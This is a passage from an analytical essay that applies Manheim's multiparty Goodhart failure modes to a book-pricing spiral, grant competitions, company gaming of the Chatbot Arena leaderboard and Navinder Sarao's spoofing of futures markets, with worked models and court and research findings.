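The hold-fixed test gives a different result for the book. If either seller's price is held fixed, at any level, the other's settles after at most one change. If bordeebook's price stays at $134.97 when profnath adopts its rule, profnath's program sets its own price to $134.74 and leaves it there. If profnath's price instead stays at $106.23, bordeebook's stays at $134.97. Even at the peak, if bordeebook's price had been held fixed, profnath would have moved to the absurd price of about $23,658,368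 and stopped.

In the threshold model, by contrast, a frozen description can contain the failure. With two agents fixed at 4 each, a third that chooses 4 still breaks the limit. The other two could be treated as part of the landscape, leaving the third with a limit of 2, which makes this an ordinary regime change with one optimizer. The book is the clearest case of a failure that a frozen description leaves out, because no fixed price for the rival reproduces the book's price climb.

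The result depends on freezing bordeebook's price. If bordeebook's *rule* is fixed instead, prices climb again, because bordeebook responds to each new price from profnath with a higher one. One could call this a single optimizer in an environment that reacts to it, but only by counting bordeebook's reaction as part of the environment.

The full-knowledge test is easier. If profnath had known that bordeebook would always ask 27 per cent more, it would have known that any price it chose would be the lower one. It could have fixed its price at $100, bordeebook would have asked $127.06, and neither price would have risen further. Poker players can never have a complete model of each other, but profnath needed only one number, which Eisen had worked out from a few days of public prices. He and the people he talked to were soon thinking about how to exploit it. Manheim classifies that sort of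 trick, in which someone quotes prices to such a program to get a discount, as input spoofing.

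## Coordination failure: competition for research grants

Unlike the two booksellers, researchers often have an obvious stake in each other's success. A cancer biologist can build on what a rival laboratory discovers, yet the two laboratories may apply for the same grant. Manheim uses competition for grants as an example of coordination failure, in which agents clash although their goals are potentially compatible. Spending on any field of science may benefit everyone, but researchers disagree about which field should get more. Each can try to win a larger share of a fixed pool by putting more effort into applications, which leaves less for research. Manheim thinks the result is sometimes a net loss.

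### Bidding for shares

In Manheim's model, agents divide a resource in proportion to their bids:

shareᵢ = xᵢ / (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ),

where xᵢ is agent i's bid. Funds are limited, so an agent that bids more has less left with which to use what it wins. Manheim doesn't solve the model, but economists have long studied a contest with the same rule.

Suppose n equal bidders compete for a prize V, and each cares only about its own share minus its own bid. If the others bid S in total, a bidder that bids x keeps V × x/(x + S) − x. Raising the bid pays as long as V × S/(x + S)² is greater than 1. When nobody can gain by changing, all the bids are equal, S is (n − 1)x, and

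x = V(n − 1)/n².

Five bidders for a prize of 100 therefore bid 16 each and spend 80 in total. Each wins a share of 20 and keeps 4 after subtracting its bid. If all five had bid 1, they would have won the same shares and kept 19. But a bidder who faces four bids of 1 does best by bidding 16, which wins a share of 80 and leaves 64. As the number of bidders grows, total spending approaches the full value of the prize.

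### When the goal really is the same

Manheim also claims that agents will overspend when they all have identical goals, but identical goals alone cannot produce this waste. If the goal is the total amount of research and every laboratory is equally good at it, it makes no difference who gets the money, and every unit spent on bidding is lost to research. Each laboratory therefore does best with the smallest bid the rules allow, whatever the others do.

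Laboratories can waste grant money on bids because they misjudge how productive the others are. Suppose two laboratories compete for 100, and each wrongly believes that the other would produce only half as much research with the money. If laboratory A wins a share s, it expects total research of 100s + 50(1 − s), minus both bids. Winning everything instead of nothing is therefore worth 50 to A. The same is true for B, so each bids 12.5, and together they use up a quarter of the fund.

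Preferences that partly differ have the same effect. If the laboratories are equally good, but each values the other's results half as much as its own, each again bids 12.5. More generally, if each of n laboratories gives the others' results a weight w between 0 and 1, total spending is

(1 − w) × V(n − 1)/n.

For five laboratories and a prize of 100, a weight of 0.5 reduces total spending from 80 to 40, and a weight of 0.9 reduces it to 8. Alignment helps more here than in some other settings, where well-aligned agents can provably still do badly together. The bids alone would not reveal whether the laboratories misjudge each other or want different things. The remedies differ because information about rivals would help only if the laboratories misjudge each other.

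Agents that share a goal can also clash without bidding for anything. If two laboratories each pick one of two equally valuable projects at random, they will duplicate each other's work half the time. This is a better example of Manheim's stronger claim than his own model, and the problem is again that neither laboratory knows what the other is doing.

### What applications cost

For *On the time spent preparing grant proposals*, Herbert, Barnett and colleagues (2013) surveyed Australian researchers who had applied in March 2012 for the main government grants for medical research. A new proposal took an average of 38 working days and a resubmitted one 28. They estimated that all 3,727 proposals together took 550 working years, at a salary cost of AU$66 million, or 14 per cent of the funder's budget. The funder accepted 731, about one in five. At the overall average of 34 days per proposal,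 applicants as a group spent about 173 working days for every grant awarded. The time estimates rely on the memories of 285 researchers, who answered before they knew whether they had won.

British figures are similar. *The costs and benefits of research grant funding peer review* (Pollitt, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of four funding schemes at 13 per cent of the value of the grants, this time including the work of reviewers and panels. Applicants bore 89 per cent of that cost. An application cost only about 3 per cent of the sum requested, but fewer than one in four applications succeeded. Only 11 per cent of the people contacted for the study replied.

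These costs are far below the 80 per cent in the five-bidder contest. One likely reason is that a grant is not profit, since the laboratory has to do the research that the grant funds. Another is that extra effort probably doesn't raise the chance of winning proportionately. If shares depended on bids raised to a power r below 1, total spending would be r times as large, so an r of 0.2 would reduce it from 80 to 16 per cent.

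Herbert and colleagues found no sign that spending more time on a proposal raised its chance of success. *To Apply or Not to Apply* (von Hippel and von Hippel, 2015) found none either among American astronomers and psychologists, whose lead researchers spent an average of 116 hours on each proposal. Spending less time could still lower a researcher's chances. Researchers with good ideas may need less time to write a convincing proposal, which could hide the benefit of extra time when different researchers are compared. Von Hippel and von Hippel did find that researchers who wrote more proposals received more funding.

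Some of the effort put into applications is also useful. In the survey by Pollitt and colleagues, 85 per cent of applicants said that applying helped them form new collaborations, and 80 per cent said that it advanced or refined their thinking.

### When some projects are better than others

The equal-bidder contest leaves out the funder's purpose in asking for proposals, which is to find the best projects. *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2019) includes it. In this model, each project has a scientific value v, which the funder cannot see. Applicants choose how strong a proposal to write, and stronger proposals take more time away from research. A strong proposal is easier to write for a good idea than for a poor one.

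If reviewers rank proposals perfectly, every project above a cut-off value v* wins a grant, and researchers with projects below it don't apply. All applicants write equally strong proposals, just strong enough that anyone below the cut-off would be worse off matching them. For a project exactly at the cut-off, the value of the research lost to writing the proposal therefore equals the value of winning.

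In Gross and Bergstrom's illustration, the values of ideas range from 0.25 to 1, and low values are common. Writing a proposal sharpens the idea, which recovers a third of the cost of writing. Their formulas give these averages per funded project. The last column adds a private reward of 0.25 for winning, such as prestige or a promotion.

| Share of projects funded | Value of the research | Research lost to writing | Research lost with a private reward |
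|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| 4% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.04 |
| 1% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.14 |

As grants become scarcer, the funded projects get better, but the research lost to preparing proposals catches up with their value. The private reward makes applicants work harder on proposals without changing which projects win. When this reward is included, the competition destroys more research than it funds in the last two rows. Gross and Bergstrom did not fit their numbers to data, so the direction of the effects is more reliable than their sizes. They also find that imperfect reviewing softens the effect, because a top applicant gains little from perfecting a proposal if reviewers can't see the improvement.

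The applicants in this model waste effort even though they know how strong the competition is and what their chances are. Ignorance can add to the waste, because Gross and Bergstrom expect applicants who underestimate the luck in reviewing to work too hard.

They also expect shorter forms to save little time, because effort depends on what a grant is worth and how many there are. The Australian funder simplified its application process in 2014, and Medical Xpress' *Grant preparation blowout despite simplified NHMRC process* (2015) reported that total time spent on applications rose.

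A partial lottery does better in the model. If a quarter of projects qualify for a draw and 4 per cent of all projects win it, the average funded project is worth 0.75 and costs 0.53, as in the first row of the table. The funded projects are of somewhat lower quality, but the net gain per grant rises from about 0.10 to 0.22.

### A limit on applications

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, has instead tried limiting the number of applications. Since the 25 September 2025 deadline, it has accepted at most six per lead investigator per calendar year. NIH (2025) explained that AI tools had enabled investigators to submit more than 40 distinct applications in a single round, though it expected the limit to affect relatively few people. It also stopped considering applications substantially developed by AI to be the applicant's original ideas.

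The case for limiting submissions is older than the AI tools. *Peer Review, Program Officers and Science Funding* describes a "Scientist's Dilemma", in which each researcher does best by submitting as many proposals as possible. If all researchers agreed to submit fewer, or were required to, they might keep the same chances of funding with less effort.

The five-bidder contest supports this if the limit binds everyone. With a maximum bid of 8, each bidder still wins 20, and total spending falls from 80 to 40. But if the maximum applies to only one bidder, the other four raise their bids from 16 to about 17.4, and total spending falls only to 77.6. A limit of six applications that affects few investigators looks more like the second case.

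Applications have kept rising. NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) reports a record 33,640 applications for the May 2026 meetings of the agency's advisory councils, which review applications before NIH makes awards. The agency already had more than 35,000 for January 2027, with small-business applications still to come. In most meetings, review panels now discuss 30 to 35 per cent of applications, down from about half.

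The limit may still have kept the numbers lower than they would otherwise have been, but its effect is hard to isolate because grants have also become scarcer. The Association of American Medical Colleges' *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026) found that the number of research project grants fell in the 2025 fiscal year and again in 2026. One cause is that NIH now pays for more projects in full at the start. According to R&D World's *What the NIH’s new funding model means for your lab*, the funding cut-off at the National Cancer Institute has dropped to the fourth percentile.

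Researchers may respond to scarcity by applying more often. A news report reposted on SoylentNews quotes the entomologist Jason Rasgon, who had submitted four proposals in one round and five in the next, and planned three to five for the round after that. With three rounds a year, this is about twice the limit. He said he had used no AI for any of the proposals.

NIH has also asked for comments on a cap of two to four concurrent grants per investigator, according to R&D World's *NIH proposes grant cap that could help some labs and strain others*. The cap would reduce the value of the prize for investigators who already held the maximum, so they would have much less reason to apply again.

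### The overfishing objection

A reader of one of Manheim's forum posts objected that people can overfish knowingly. Each fleet keeps all of its extra catch but bears only part of the damage, so it may overfish even if it knows the consequences. The reader accepted that Manheim's agents, unlike those in the textbook case, don't know what the others are doing, but thought coordination failures looked like a large-scale prisoner's dilemma.

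In the post, Manheim explained that he did not simply use game theory because it usually assumes that agents reason perfectly and know each other's objectives, both of which he considers impossible in practice. He argued that the failures he describes become possible when agents are not assumed to know each other's objectives. In his reply to the reader, he agreed that there was a great deal of related research and pointed to work in economics and public policy on managing shared resources. He added that game theorists had told him that very minor changes to a problem could upset their solutions. He was unsure how useful tracing all the connections would be for applied work on AI coordination.

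This is a reasonable answer to how his work relates to other fields, but it does not rebut the point about fish, which also applies to grants. Knowing the others' plans gives a laboratory no reason to bid less. In the five-bidder contest, a laboratory that knows the other four will bid 16 keeps 4 if it also bids 16. If it bids 1, it wins about 1.5 and keeps about 0.5.

### Is there a metric?

Manheim's models of accidental steering and adversarial misalignment each include a metric M, but his resource-contention model defines only shares and goals. It is therefore unclear which quantity is supposed to stop tracking which.

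For the funder, the metric is the strength of a proposal and the goal is valuable research. In Gross and Bergstrom's model, a funder with perfect reviewers still picks the best projects, however much effort the applicants waste. Strong proposals take more effort to produce, but the relation between metric and goal that matters for the decision still holds. This is therefore not a Goodhart failure under Manheim and Garrabrant's definition, which requires that relation to collapse.

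Real reviewers are less reliable. Herbert and colleagues asked researchers with several proposals to rank them, and found no agreement between the rankings and the funding decisions. But they had no evidence that competition caused the mismatch, and researchers may be poor judges of their own work.

A university that promotes people for winning grants is a more promising candidate. Gross and Bergstrom blame many of the private rewards on administrators who use grant success as a metric. In the lower rows of the table, such rewards turn a small gain for science into a loss, so pursuing the metric harms the goal. Even then, the grants go to the researchers with the best projects, so the metric still ranks people correctly, although it makes them less productive.

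AI-written proposals could produce a more ordinary Goodhart failure. If software can write an equally strong proposal for any idea, a proposal's strength becomes a poorer guide to the idea's value. However, NIH's figures are for the number of applications and don't show whether its reviewers have become worse at finding good projects.

### Frozen rivals and known rivals

Suppose all five self-interested laboratories start by bidding 1. If four of them stay there, the fifth can move to 16 and keep 64, so nothing has gone wrong for it. If all five are bidding 16, the fifth keeps 4, which is the most it can get while the other four bids are fixed. It can get the other 15 units only if everyone bids less. A single-optimizer description therefore leaves out the failure, and the case fails the hold-fixed test. It also fails the full-knowledge test, because a correct prediction doesn't change the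 laboratory's best bid.

The two laboratories that share a goal but underrate each other give the opposite results. With B's bid fixed at 12.5, A still wastes 12.5 units that it would rather have spent on research. If A learns how well B would use the money, it stops bidding. The case passes both tests and can be described with just one optimizer that has a mistaken belief about its surroundings.

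Manheim's account of resource contention only partly fits competition for grants. If the laboratories share a goal and waste money because they misjudge each other, his explanation is right, but a multiparty category is unnecessary. Such a category is necessary if the laboratories compete for their own benefit, but then their ignorance of each other doesn't cause the failure.

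## Adversarial misalignment: AI companies and the Chatbot Arena leaderboard

In adversarial misalignment, one party gains because another party's model of the situation is incomplete. This differs from competition for a grant, which a laboratory can win without the funder misjudging its proposal. Rankings of language models are a well-documented case of adversarial misalignment. Many people compare models by the public Chatbot Arena leaderboard, and the companies that build them know far more than most readers about how the scores are produced.

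The leaderboard began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. The project grew into a company called LMArena, which now calls itself Arena. Visitors to its website enter a prompt, receive answers from two anonymous models, and vote for the better answer or declare a tie. The operators call each comparison a battle.

### From votes to ratings

Simply counting wins would penalize a model that happened to meet strong opponents. The leaderboard therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each language model i a positive strength πᵢ and assumes that

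P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ).

The software calculates the strengths that make the recorded votes most likely. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, it rates A above C even if A and C were never compared. The published Arena score puts these strengths on a scale like the one used for chess ratings, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. A lead of 20 points means winning about 53 per cent of battles, and a lead of 100 points about 64 per cent.

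The operators also correct for some of the voters' habits. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the calculation has adjusted since May 2026 for a bias towards the answer on the left in one type of battle.

People use the rankings to judge how helpful a model is, and companies use them in marketing (The Decoder, *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*). LMArena (2026) named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies that use its evaluations to improve their models. It also sells evaluations to AI companies and other firms. In October 2026, investors valued the business at $3.1 billion (Cadena 3, *La plataforma de IA Arena alcanza una valoración de 3.1 mil millones*).

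The metric user here is a reader who picks a model by its rank. M is the Arena score, G is how well the model would serve that reader, and the metric targets are the companies.

### Private tests

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined records of 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 providers. Many of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, an AI company with models on the leaderboard. They began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in fewer battles than its rivals.

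"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that some companies tested several unreleased variants at the same time under anonymous names, saw the scores, and published only the one they preferred. In about 5,800 battles collected from the website between January and March 2025, it identified 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google, but none from academic laboratories. A separate leaderboard for models that handle images had 16 more from Meta.

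LMArena disputed that this was an unstated policy or a privilege. It wrote in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any company could submit as many variants as capacity allowed, and that Cohere itself had tested nine since January 2025. But it promised that a future version of the policy would explicitly allow everyone to test multiple variants. The existing policy had evidently not made this clear, so a small company could easily have read it without realizing that its rivals were choosing among dozens of scores.

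The scores are private, so nobody outside Meta and LMArena can say how much the 27 tests helped. Singh and colleagues simulated the effect. They report a gain of about 50 points from 20 variants in one passage of their paper, but about 100 points from only 10 variants in another. If the variants' scores follow a normal distribution, the first figure implies a standard deviation of about 27 points and the second about 65, so they can't both describe the same simulation. LMArena objected that the critics had picked the spread arbitrarily. Its own analysis gave a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

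Singh and colleagues also tested the leaderboard directly by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling the operators that they were the same. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models in between. LMArena replied that the confidence intervals, roughly 20 points either way, overlapped, and that the difference was ordinary statistical noise. This is true but doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that can submit identical copies and publish only the higher score benefits from that noise.

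### The best of 27

Suppose a company tests 27 variants that all have a true score of 1200, and each measured score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of 27 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 2.0 standard deviations above the mean. If the company publishes only its highest score, it can therefore expect to publish about 1220 for a model whose true score is 1200.

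A standard error of 10 points is realistic. Ignoring ties, it corresponds to roughly 1,200 votes against equally strong opponents whose own scores are well established. At that standard error, the expected excess is about 6 points with two variants, 15 with ten, and 22 with fifty, so the first few tests add the most. LMArena's figure of 11 points for 50 tests would follow from a standard error of about 5, which is not far from the 6 or so that 3,000 votes should give.

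Much of the dispute over the size of the effect therefore depends on how much variants differ. If their true scores also vary, with a standard deviation of 10, the best measured score among 27 will be about 28 points above the average, and half of that lead will reflect a higher true score. LMArena argues that a good benchmark should help companies find their best model, and the argument is sound for this half. Singh and colleagues also submitted two different versions of a larger Aya-Vision model, which scored 1059 and 1097. That gap is a little more than twice its standard error, so voters probably did prefer the higher-scoring version.

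The luck matters most when companies test different numbers of variants. If a rival submits a single model with a true score of 1210, its expected score is 1210, and it will usually rank below the company whose 27 variants all have a true score of 1200. If every company tested 27 equally good variants, all the scores would be about 20 points too high, but their order would be right on average.

Later votes reduce the excess, because the winner's luck in the private test doesn't carry over to them. If the published score combines n private votes with m new ones, the excess falls to

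20 × n / (n + m).

With 1,200 private votes, adding 1,200 new ones would reduce the expected excess to 10 points, and adding 10,800 would reduce it to 2. If the operator discarded the private votes and used only new ones, the expected excess would be zero. LMArena is therefore right that the bias disappears as votes accumulate. But the score is most inflated at launch, when a high rank is probably worth most to the company.

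### Access to the votes

Companies can also train on what visitors ask. A company that serves its own model receives every prompt sent to that model, but a company whose model runs on someone else's servers can request only a fifth of the data from its model's battles. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4 per cent of all the leaderboard's data and Google 19.2 per cent. On some days a single model from either company took part in 34 per cent of battles, while no model from the smaller company Reka ever exceeded 3.3 per cent. Private variants also bring in data, and when Cohere went from one variant to three, its share of the prompts rose from 5.9 to 19.4 per cent.

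LMArena answered that open models accounted for 40.9 per cent of the battles, and that the critics' figure of 8.8 per cent left out models such as Llama. The paper gives 8.9 per cent for fully open-source models and 29.7 per cent for those that disclose only their weights (the numbers that training produces), which together make 38.6 per cent, close to LMArena's figure. LMArena also said it showed the best models more often to improve visitors' experience.

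To measure how much training on the leaderboard's data helps a model, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a Cohere model in the same way, except that 0, 30 or 70 per cent of the training examples came from the leaderboard's battles. They then compared each copy with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the leaderboard, using another language model as the judge.

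| Share of leaderboard data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, fell slightly. Part of the advantage may come from repeated prompts, since 7.3 per cent of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word the following month.

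LMArena pointed out that no human voted in this experiment. Singh and colleagues had chosen ArenaHard because its results correlated 98.6 per cent with the leaderboard's. However, that correlation describes existing models and may not hold for a model trained specifically on such prompts, so using ArenaHard as a proxy for the leaderboard is itself open to Goodhart's law. The exam is also a poor test of whether the gain was real, because a model can get better at open-ended requests without learning any more chemistry. The experiment does show that a company with more of this data can improve a great deal on this kind of prompt, but it doesn't measure how much that would raise the model's Arena score.

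### The Llama 4 version that users could not get

In early April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard. The news article *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* reports that users were puzzled because they found Maverick worse than some models ranked below it. Meta had entered a slightly different version of the model, "optimized for conversationality".

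Willison (2025) reproduced the statement in which LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customized to appeal to human preferences. LMArena also released more than 2,000 battles for inspection and added the public version of the model. The Decoder reported in *Popular AI benchmark LMArena allegedly favors large providers, study claims* that the public version did significantly worse.

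More votes would not have corrected this score because, as far as anyone knows, voters did prefer the tuned version and would have kept preferring it. If G is whatever visitors to the website like, the score was accurate for the model they saw. It misled people who took it to describe a model they could download. Meta's case therefore combines two problems that need different remedies. Fresh votes on the best-scoring variant remove the part of its score that came from luck, but only a rule about what companies may enter can prevent them from entering a different model from the one they release.

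### The present rules

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* sets out the current policy. Companies may still test several variants anonymously before release. Arena collects at least 1,000 votes for each variant, tells the company the result privately and removes it. The company can also withdraw a variant earlier.

If the company later releases a model it tested this way, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes have come in. It introduced this label in September 2025. In its reply to Singh and colleagues, LMArena had planned to require 2,000 new votes, but only when a company had tested more than ten variants in parallel. The current rule covers every anonymously tested model, but it doesn't specify how many new votes are needed or whether the private votes still count. Arena has occasionally used only newer votes. In July 2026, for example, it recalculated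 several scores for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 from votes since the start of that month, without giving a reason in its changelog.

Other rules address what happened with Llama 4. A company that offers a model on the website before releasing it publicly must confirm in writing that the public version will be identical and release it within two weeks of the score. Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if the two versions differ. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (30 April 2026) already contained these conditions.

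Singh and colleagues had also asked the operators to publish every private score permanently and to limit each company to a fixed number of variants, for example three at a time. Arena has done neither, although it now keeps a public list of retired models, which they had also requested. Its policy allows any company to test multiple variants, subject to the system's constraints. The same rule now applies to every company, but one that trains 27 candidates will still gain more from it than one that trains two.

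### Two models of adversarial misalignment

The paper in which Manheim defined the five modes contains two toy models of adversarial misalignment. One is the Campbell's law model from his work with Garrabrant, with slight changes. The metric user wants G but selects on

M = G + X,

where X is an error. The target has a goal of its own, G_A, and selects on

M_A = G_A × X.

This is a strange metric for the target to choose, because the product is high when G_A and X are both large and positive, but also when both are large and negative. A shortlist of cases with a high M_A therefore contains as many cases the target dislikes as cases it likes. But the user then keeps the cases with a high G + X, which removes most of those with a negative X, and these are the ones the target dislikes.

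Manheim and Garrabrant claim that G_A and M_A are uncorrelated before the user selects if X is normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ². The later paper repeats this. It is true only if μ is zero. When G_A and X are independent,

Cov(G_A, G_A × X) = μ × Var(G_A),

so any other mean produces a correlation. If μ and σ are both 1 and G_A is standard normal, the correlation is already 0.71 before anybody selects anything.

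With a mean of zero the model works as they describe. Let G, X and G_A be independent standard normal variables, and let the user keep the top tenth by M. Among the cases that remain, X averages 1.24 and X² averages 2.12. The correlation between the target's goal and its metric is then

1.24 / √2.12 ≈ 0.85.

The target has turned a useless metric into a good one by relying on the user's selection.

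It is less clear that the user suffers. Suppose the target first reduces the field to the top tenth by M_A, and the user then keeps the top tenth of what remains by M. The target's goal averages about 1.25 in the final selection, although neither step alone would have moved it from zero. The user's goal averages about 1.2, compared with 1.24 without the target's interference. The user loses almost nothing unless the two goals conflict, and the model doesn't specify whether they do.

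Manheim's other model, adversarial goal poisoning, makes the conflict explicit: the victim wants some quantity to be high, and the opponent wants it to be low. The victim sees only noisy readings of the quantity and ignores how noisy each one is. The opponent knows how noisy they are, so it can steer the victim towards cases with unreliable readings, where the highest reading depends most on luck.

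The noise in a leaderboard score depends on the number of votes. Suppose a company could collect 32,400 private votes in total for equally good variants. If it split them among 27 variants, the best score would be about 20 points too high. If it split them among three, the best score would be only about 3 points too high. The company therefore gains more from many short tests than from a few long ones, and a reader who sees only the score cannot tell which it ran.

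Neither model quite fits the companies' motives. A company that publishes the best of its 27 scores is selecting on the readers' own metric, without the product in the Campbell's law model. It wants readers to choose its AI model, good or bad, whereas the opponent in the goal-poisoning model wants them to end up with a bad one. The closest match is the landowner who submits the best of ten forecasts, a non-causal cobra effect, except that here nobody designed the reward, and readers pay more attention to whatever ranks first. The case still meets Manheim's definition of adversarial misalignment, because readers who treat each score as the result of a single test have an incomplete model of what companies can do.

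### Regressional Goodhart by another hand

Statistically, picking the best of 27 scores is regressional Goodhart, because selecting for a high score also selects for error that raised it. The arithmetic is the same whether the reader or the company does the selecting.

The second party does affect whether the reader can correct for the inflated score. A wind-turbine firm that picks the best of 27 sites knows how many it compared and can lower its expectations accordingly. A reader of the leaderboard sees one score and a confidence interval that doesn't account for the other 26 variants. If the reader knew the number of tests and their standard error, they could subtract the expected inflation of 20 points. Publishing all the private scores would be even better, because readers could also see how much the variants differed.

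Private selection also affects the ranking. In the simplest regressional model, the site with the highest forecast is still the best bet, but on the leaderboard the model with the highest score may not be, if its maker tested more variants than the others. The same problem can arise without an opponent. A firm that measured some sites for a week and others for a year would also have trouble comparing their forecasts. Private selection is therefore a new cause of an old failure. It is adversarial because the party who benefits also controls the information needed to correct it.

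Training on the leaderboard's prompts gives a model an advantage through a different mechanism. It changes the model itself, so the advantage isn't due to luck and persists when new votes come in. This is a failure only if the skills don't carry over to readers' own work. In that case it resembles extremal Goodhart, because companies have pushed their models into a region where voters' preferences predict general usefulness less well.

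### Rigged votes

A company could also try to rig the voting, for example by hiring people who recognize its model by the style of its answers and vote for it regardless of quality. Studies of rigged votes belong under input spoofing because such votes are false evidence. In a private test, the votes are real, but the company chooses which results to publish.

The Decoder described a study by researchers at MIT and IBM in which removing two of 57,477 votes replaced one version of OpenAI's GPT-4 with another in first place. In both of the removed votes, the leading model had lost to a much weaker one. The study tested how fragile the ranking is, not how easily it can be rigged, since an outsider can add votes but not delete them, and the researchers searched for the most influential votes. The result is also stronger evidence of how close the two versions were than of how fragile the rest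 of the ranking is.

Arena has filtered out users with statistically anomalous voting patterns since September 2025. In January 2026, it began more consistently applying its checks for answers that reveal a model's identity. Neither filter would affect a score picked as the best of 27, because all the votes are valid.

### Fixed companies and known companies

By April 2025, the companies had finished their private tests. If we hold their actions fixed from then on, the top-ranked model's score is still too high, and a reader who chose that model still overestimates it. The case therefore passes the hold-fixed test. It can be described with a single optimizer, the reader, who relies on scores that are too high for some companies' models.

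The answer changes if the failing party is everyone who adopted the leaderboard as a standard. Suppose companies originally submitted one model each and began testing dozens only because so many people relied on the ranks. If they had kept submitting one model each, there would have been no excess, so the case fails the test. Singh and colleagues suspect that private testing of several variants was a long-standing practice, but their count of variants begins in January 2025, so it is uncertain how accurate the supposed history is.

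Private selection passes the full-knowledge test more clearly. A reader who correctly predicts that a company will publish the best of 27 equally good variants can correct the score. The correction removes the error that the company added, though some random error remains, as it would for any model with so few votes. Meta's entry of a version that nobody else can use also passes, because a reader who knows that Meta will do this will ignore the score altogether.

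Training on the leaderboard's data is a less clear case. A reader who knows that a company did this has reason to discount its score but doesn't know by how much, because correctly predicting the company's conduct doesn't show how well its model handles other work. The reader would have to test the model on that work, and would then need the leaderboard less.

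## Input spoofing and filtering: false orders in a futures market

Traders can spoof a market with false orders, much as people can spoof a leaderboard with rigged votes. In Manheim's market example, a trader posts orders and quickly cancels them to lure others into buying or selling. Navinder Sarao, who traded alone in west London, did this for years, and the criminal and civil cases against him document it in unusual detail.

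Sarao mostly traded the E-mini S&P 500, a futures contract whose value follows an index of large US companies, on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange.

### Reading the order book

An order book lists the offers to buy and sell that nobody has accepted yet. According to the *Consent Order of Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, 2016), which settled the civil case, the exchange showed traders the total number of contracts at each of the ten nearest prices on either side, but not whose orders they were. Prices move in steps called ticks. Buyers must take the lowest offer first, so an order to sell three ticks above that offer cannot be filled until the market rises.

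Many traders and their programs compare the two sides of the book. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, measure the imbalance as

IR = N(offer) / N(bid),

the number of contracts for sale divided by the number that buyers are bidding for. If the ratio is high, a program may infer that sellers outnumber buyers and that the price will soon fall. The visible imbalance is the metric, and it stands in for the real supply and demand.

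Suppose, with invented numbers, that the price is equally likely to rise or fall, and that the book is heavy with sell orders before 60 per cent of falls and 20 per cent of rises. When the book is heavy, the probability of a fall is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 75 per cent. Now somebody adds large sell orders in half of the periods when the book would not have been heavy, regardless of where the price is heading. The book is then heavy before 80 per cent of falls and 60 per cent of rises, so the probability of a fall when it is heavy drops to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.6), or about 57 per cent. A program that still assumes 75 per cent will sell too readily.

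The false orders in this example don't move the price, but in a real market they can, because programs that sell on the signal push the price down. While the orders stay in the book, the signal seems correct and the person who posted them can buy at the lower price.

### How Sarao kept his orders from trading

In the *Plea Agreement* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2016), Sarao admitted to this kind of cycle. He would sell contracts, post sell orders he did not intend to trade, and buy them back at the resulting lower price. He could also do the reverse with buy orders. He used two programs and two manual methods.

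The program he used most posted four to six large sell orders, one tick apart, generally starting at least three or four ticks above the lowest offer. When the market moved, the program moved all of them within about half a second, which kept them out of buyers' reach. Together, the orders averaged about 2,000 contracts, with a face value of $129 million.

Sarao's other program kept moving his order to the back of the exchange's queue. Orders at the same price trade in order of arrival, but increasing an order's size moves it to the back. The program added one contract to his order whenever another trader joined the queue with an order of a certain size. He posted orders by hand for 2,000 contracts, the largest the exchange allowed, at the best price, and traded smaller amounts on the other side. He also left orders for a few hundred contracts slightly away from the best price.

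The consent order gives separate figures for three of the methods.

| Method | Orders posted | How much of it traded | Profit per contract on his real trades, compared with normal | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layered sell orders | 19,888 | 90 orders, at least in part | At least 1.7 times | $9.7 million |
| Back of the queue | 2,136 | 3.5% of contracts | At least 3.2 times | $1.3 million |
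| 2,000-contract orders | About 800 | 0.4% of contracts | More than 16 times | $1.9 million |

On 6 May 2010 Sarao ran the layering program for more than four hours and 25 minutes in total. One stretch lasted from 12:17 to 2:40 p.m. New York time, with orders for 3,000 contracts and later 3,600. These were worth between $170 million and $200 million and made up 20 to 29 per cent of all sell orders in the visible book. That day the program modified its orders more than 81,000 times, and only 81 contracts traded. He also posted 135 manual orders for a total of 32,046 contracts and cancelled 132 of those orders before any part traded.

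### Plea, sentence and penalties

US law defines spoofing as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". The trader must have this intent when posting the order, so a trader who cancels after a change of mind has not spoofed. The court found that Sarao had violated this provision only from 16 July 2011 onwards. For his conduct on 6 May 2010, it relied on older rules against price manipulation.

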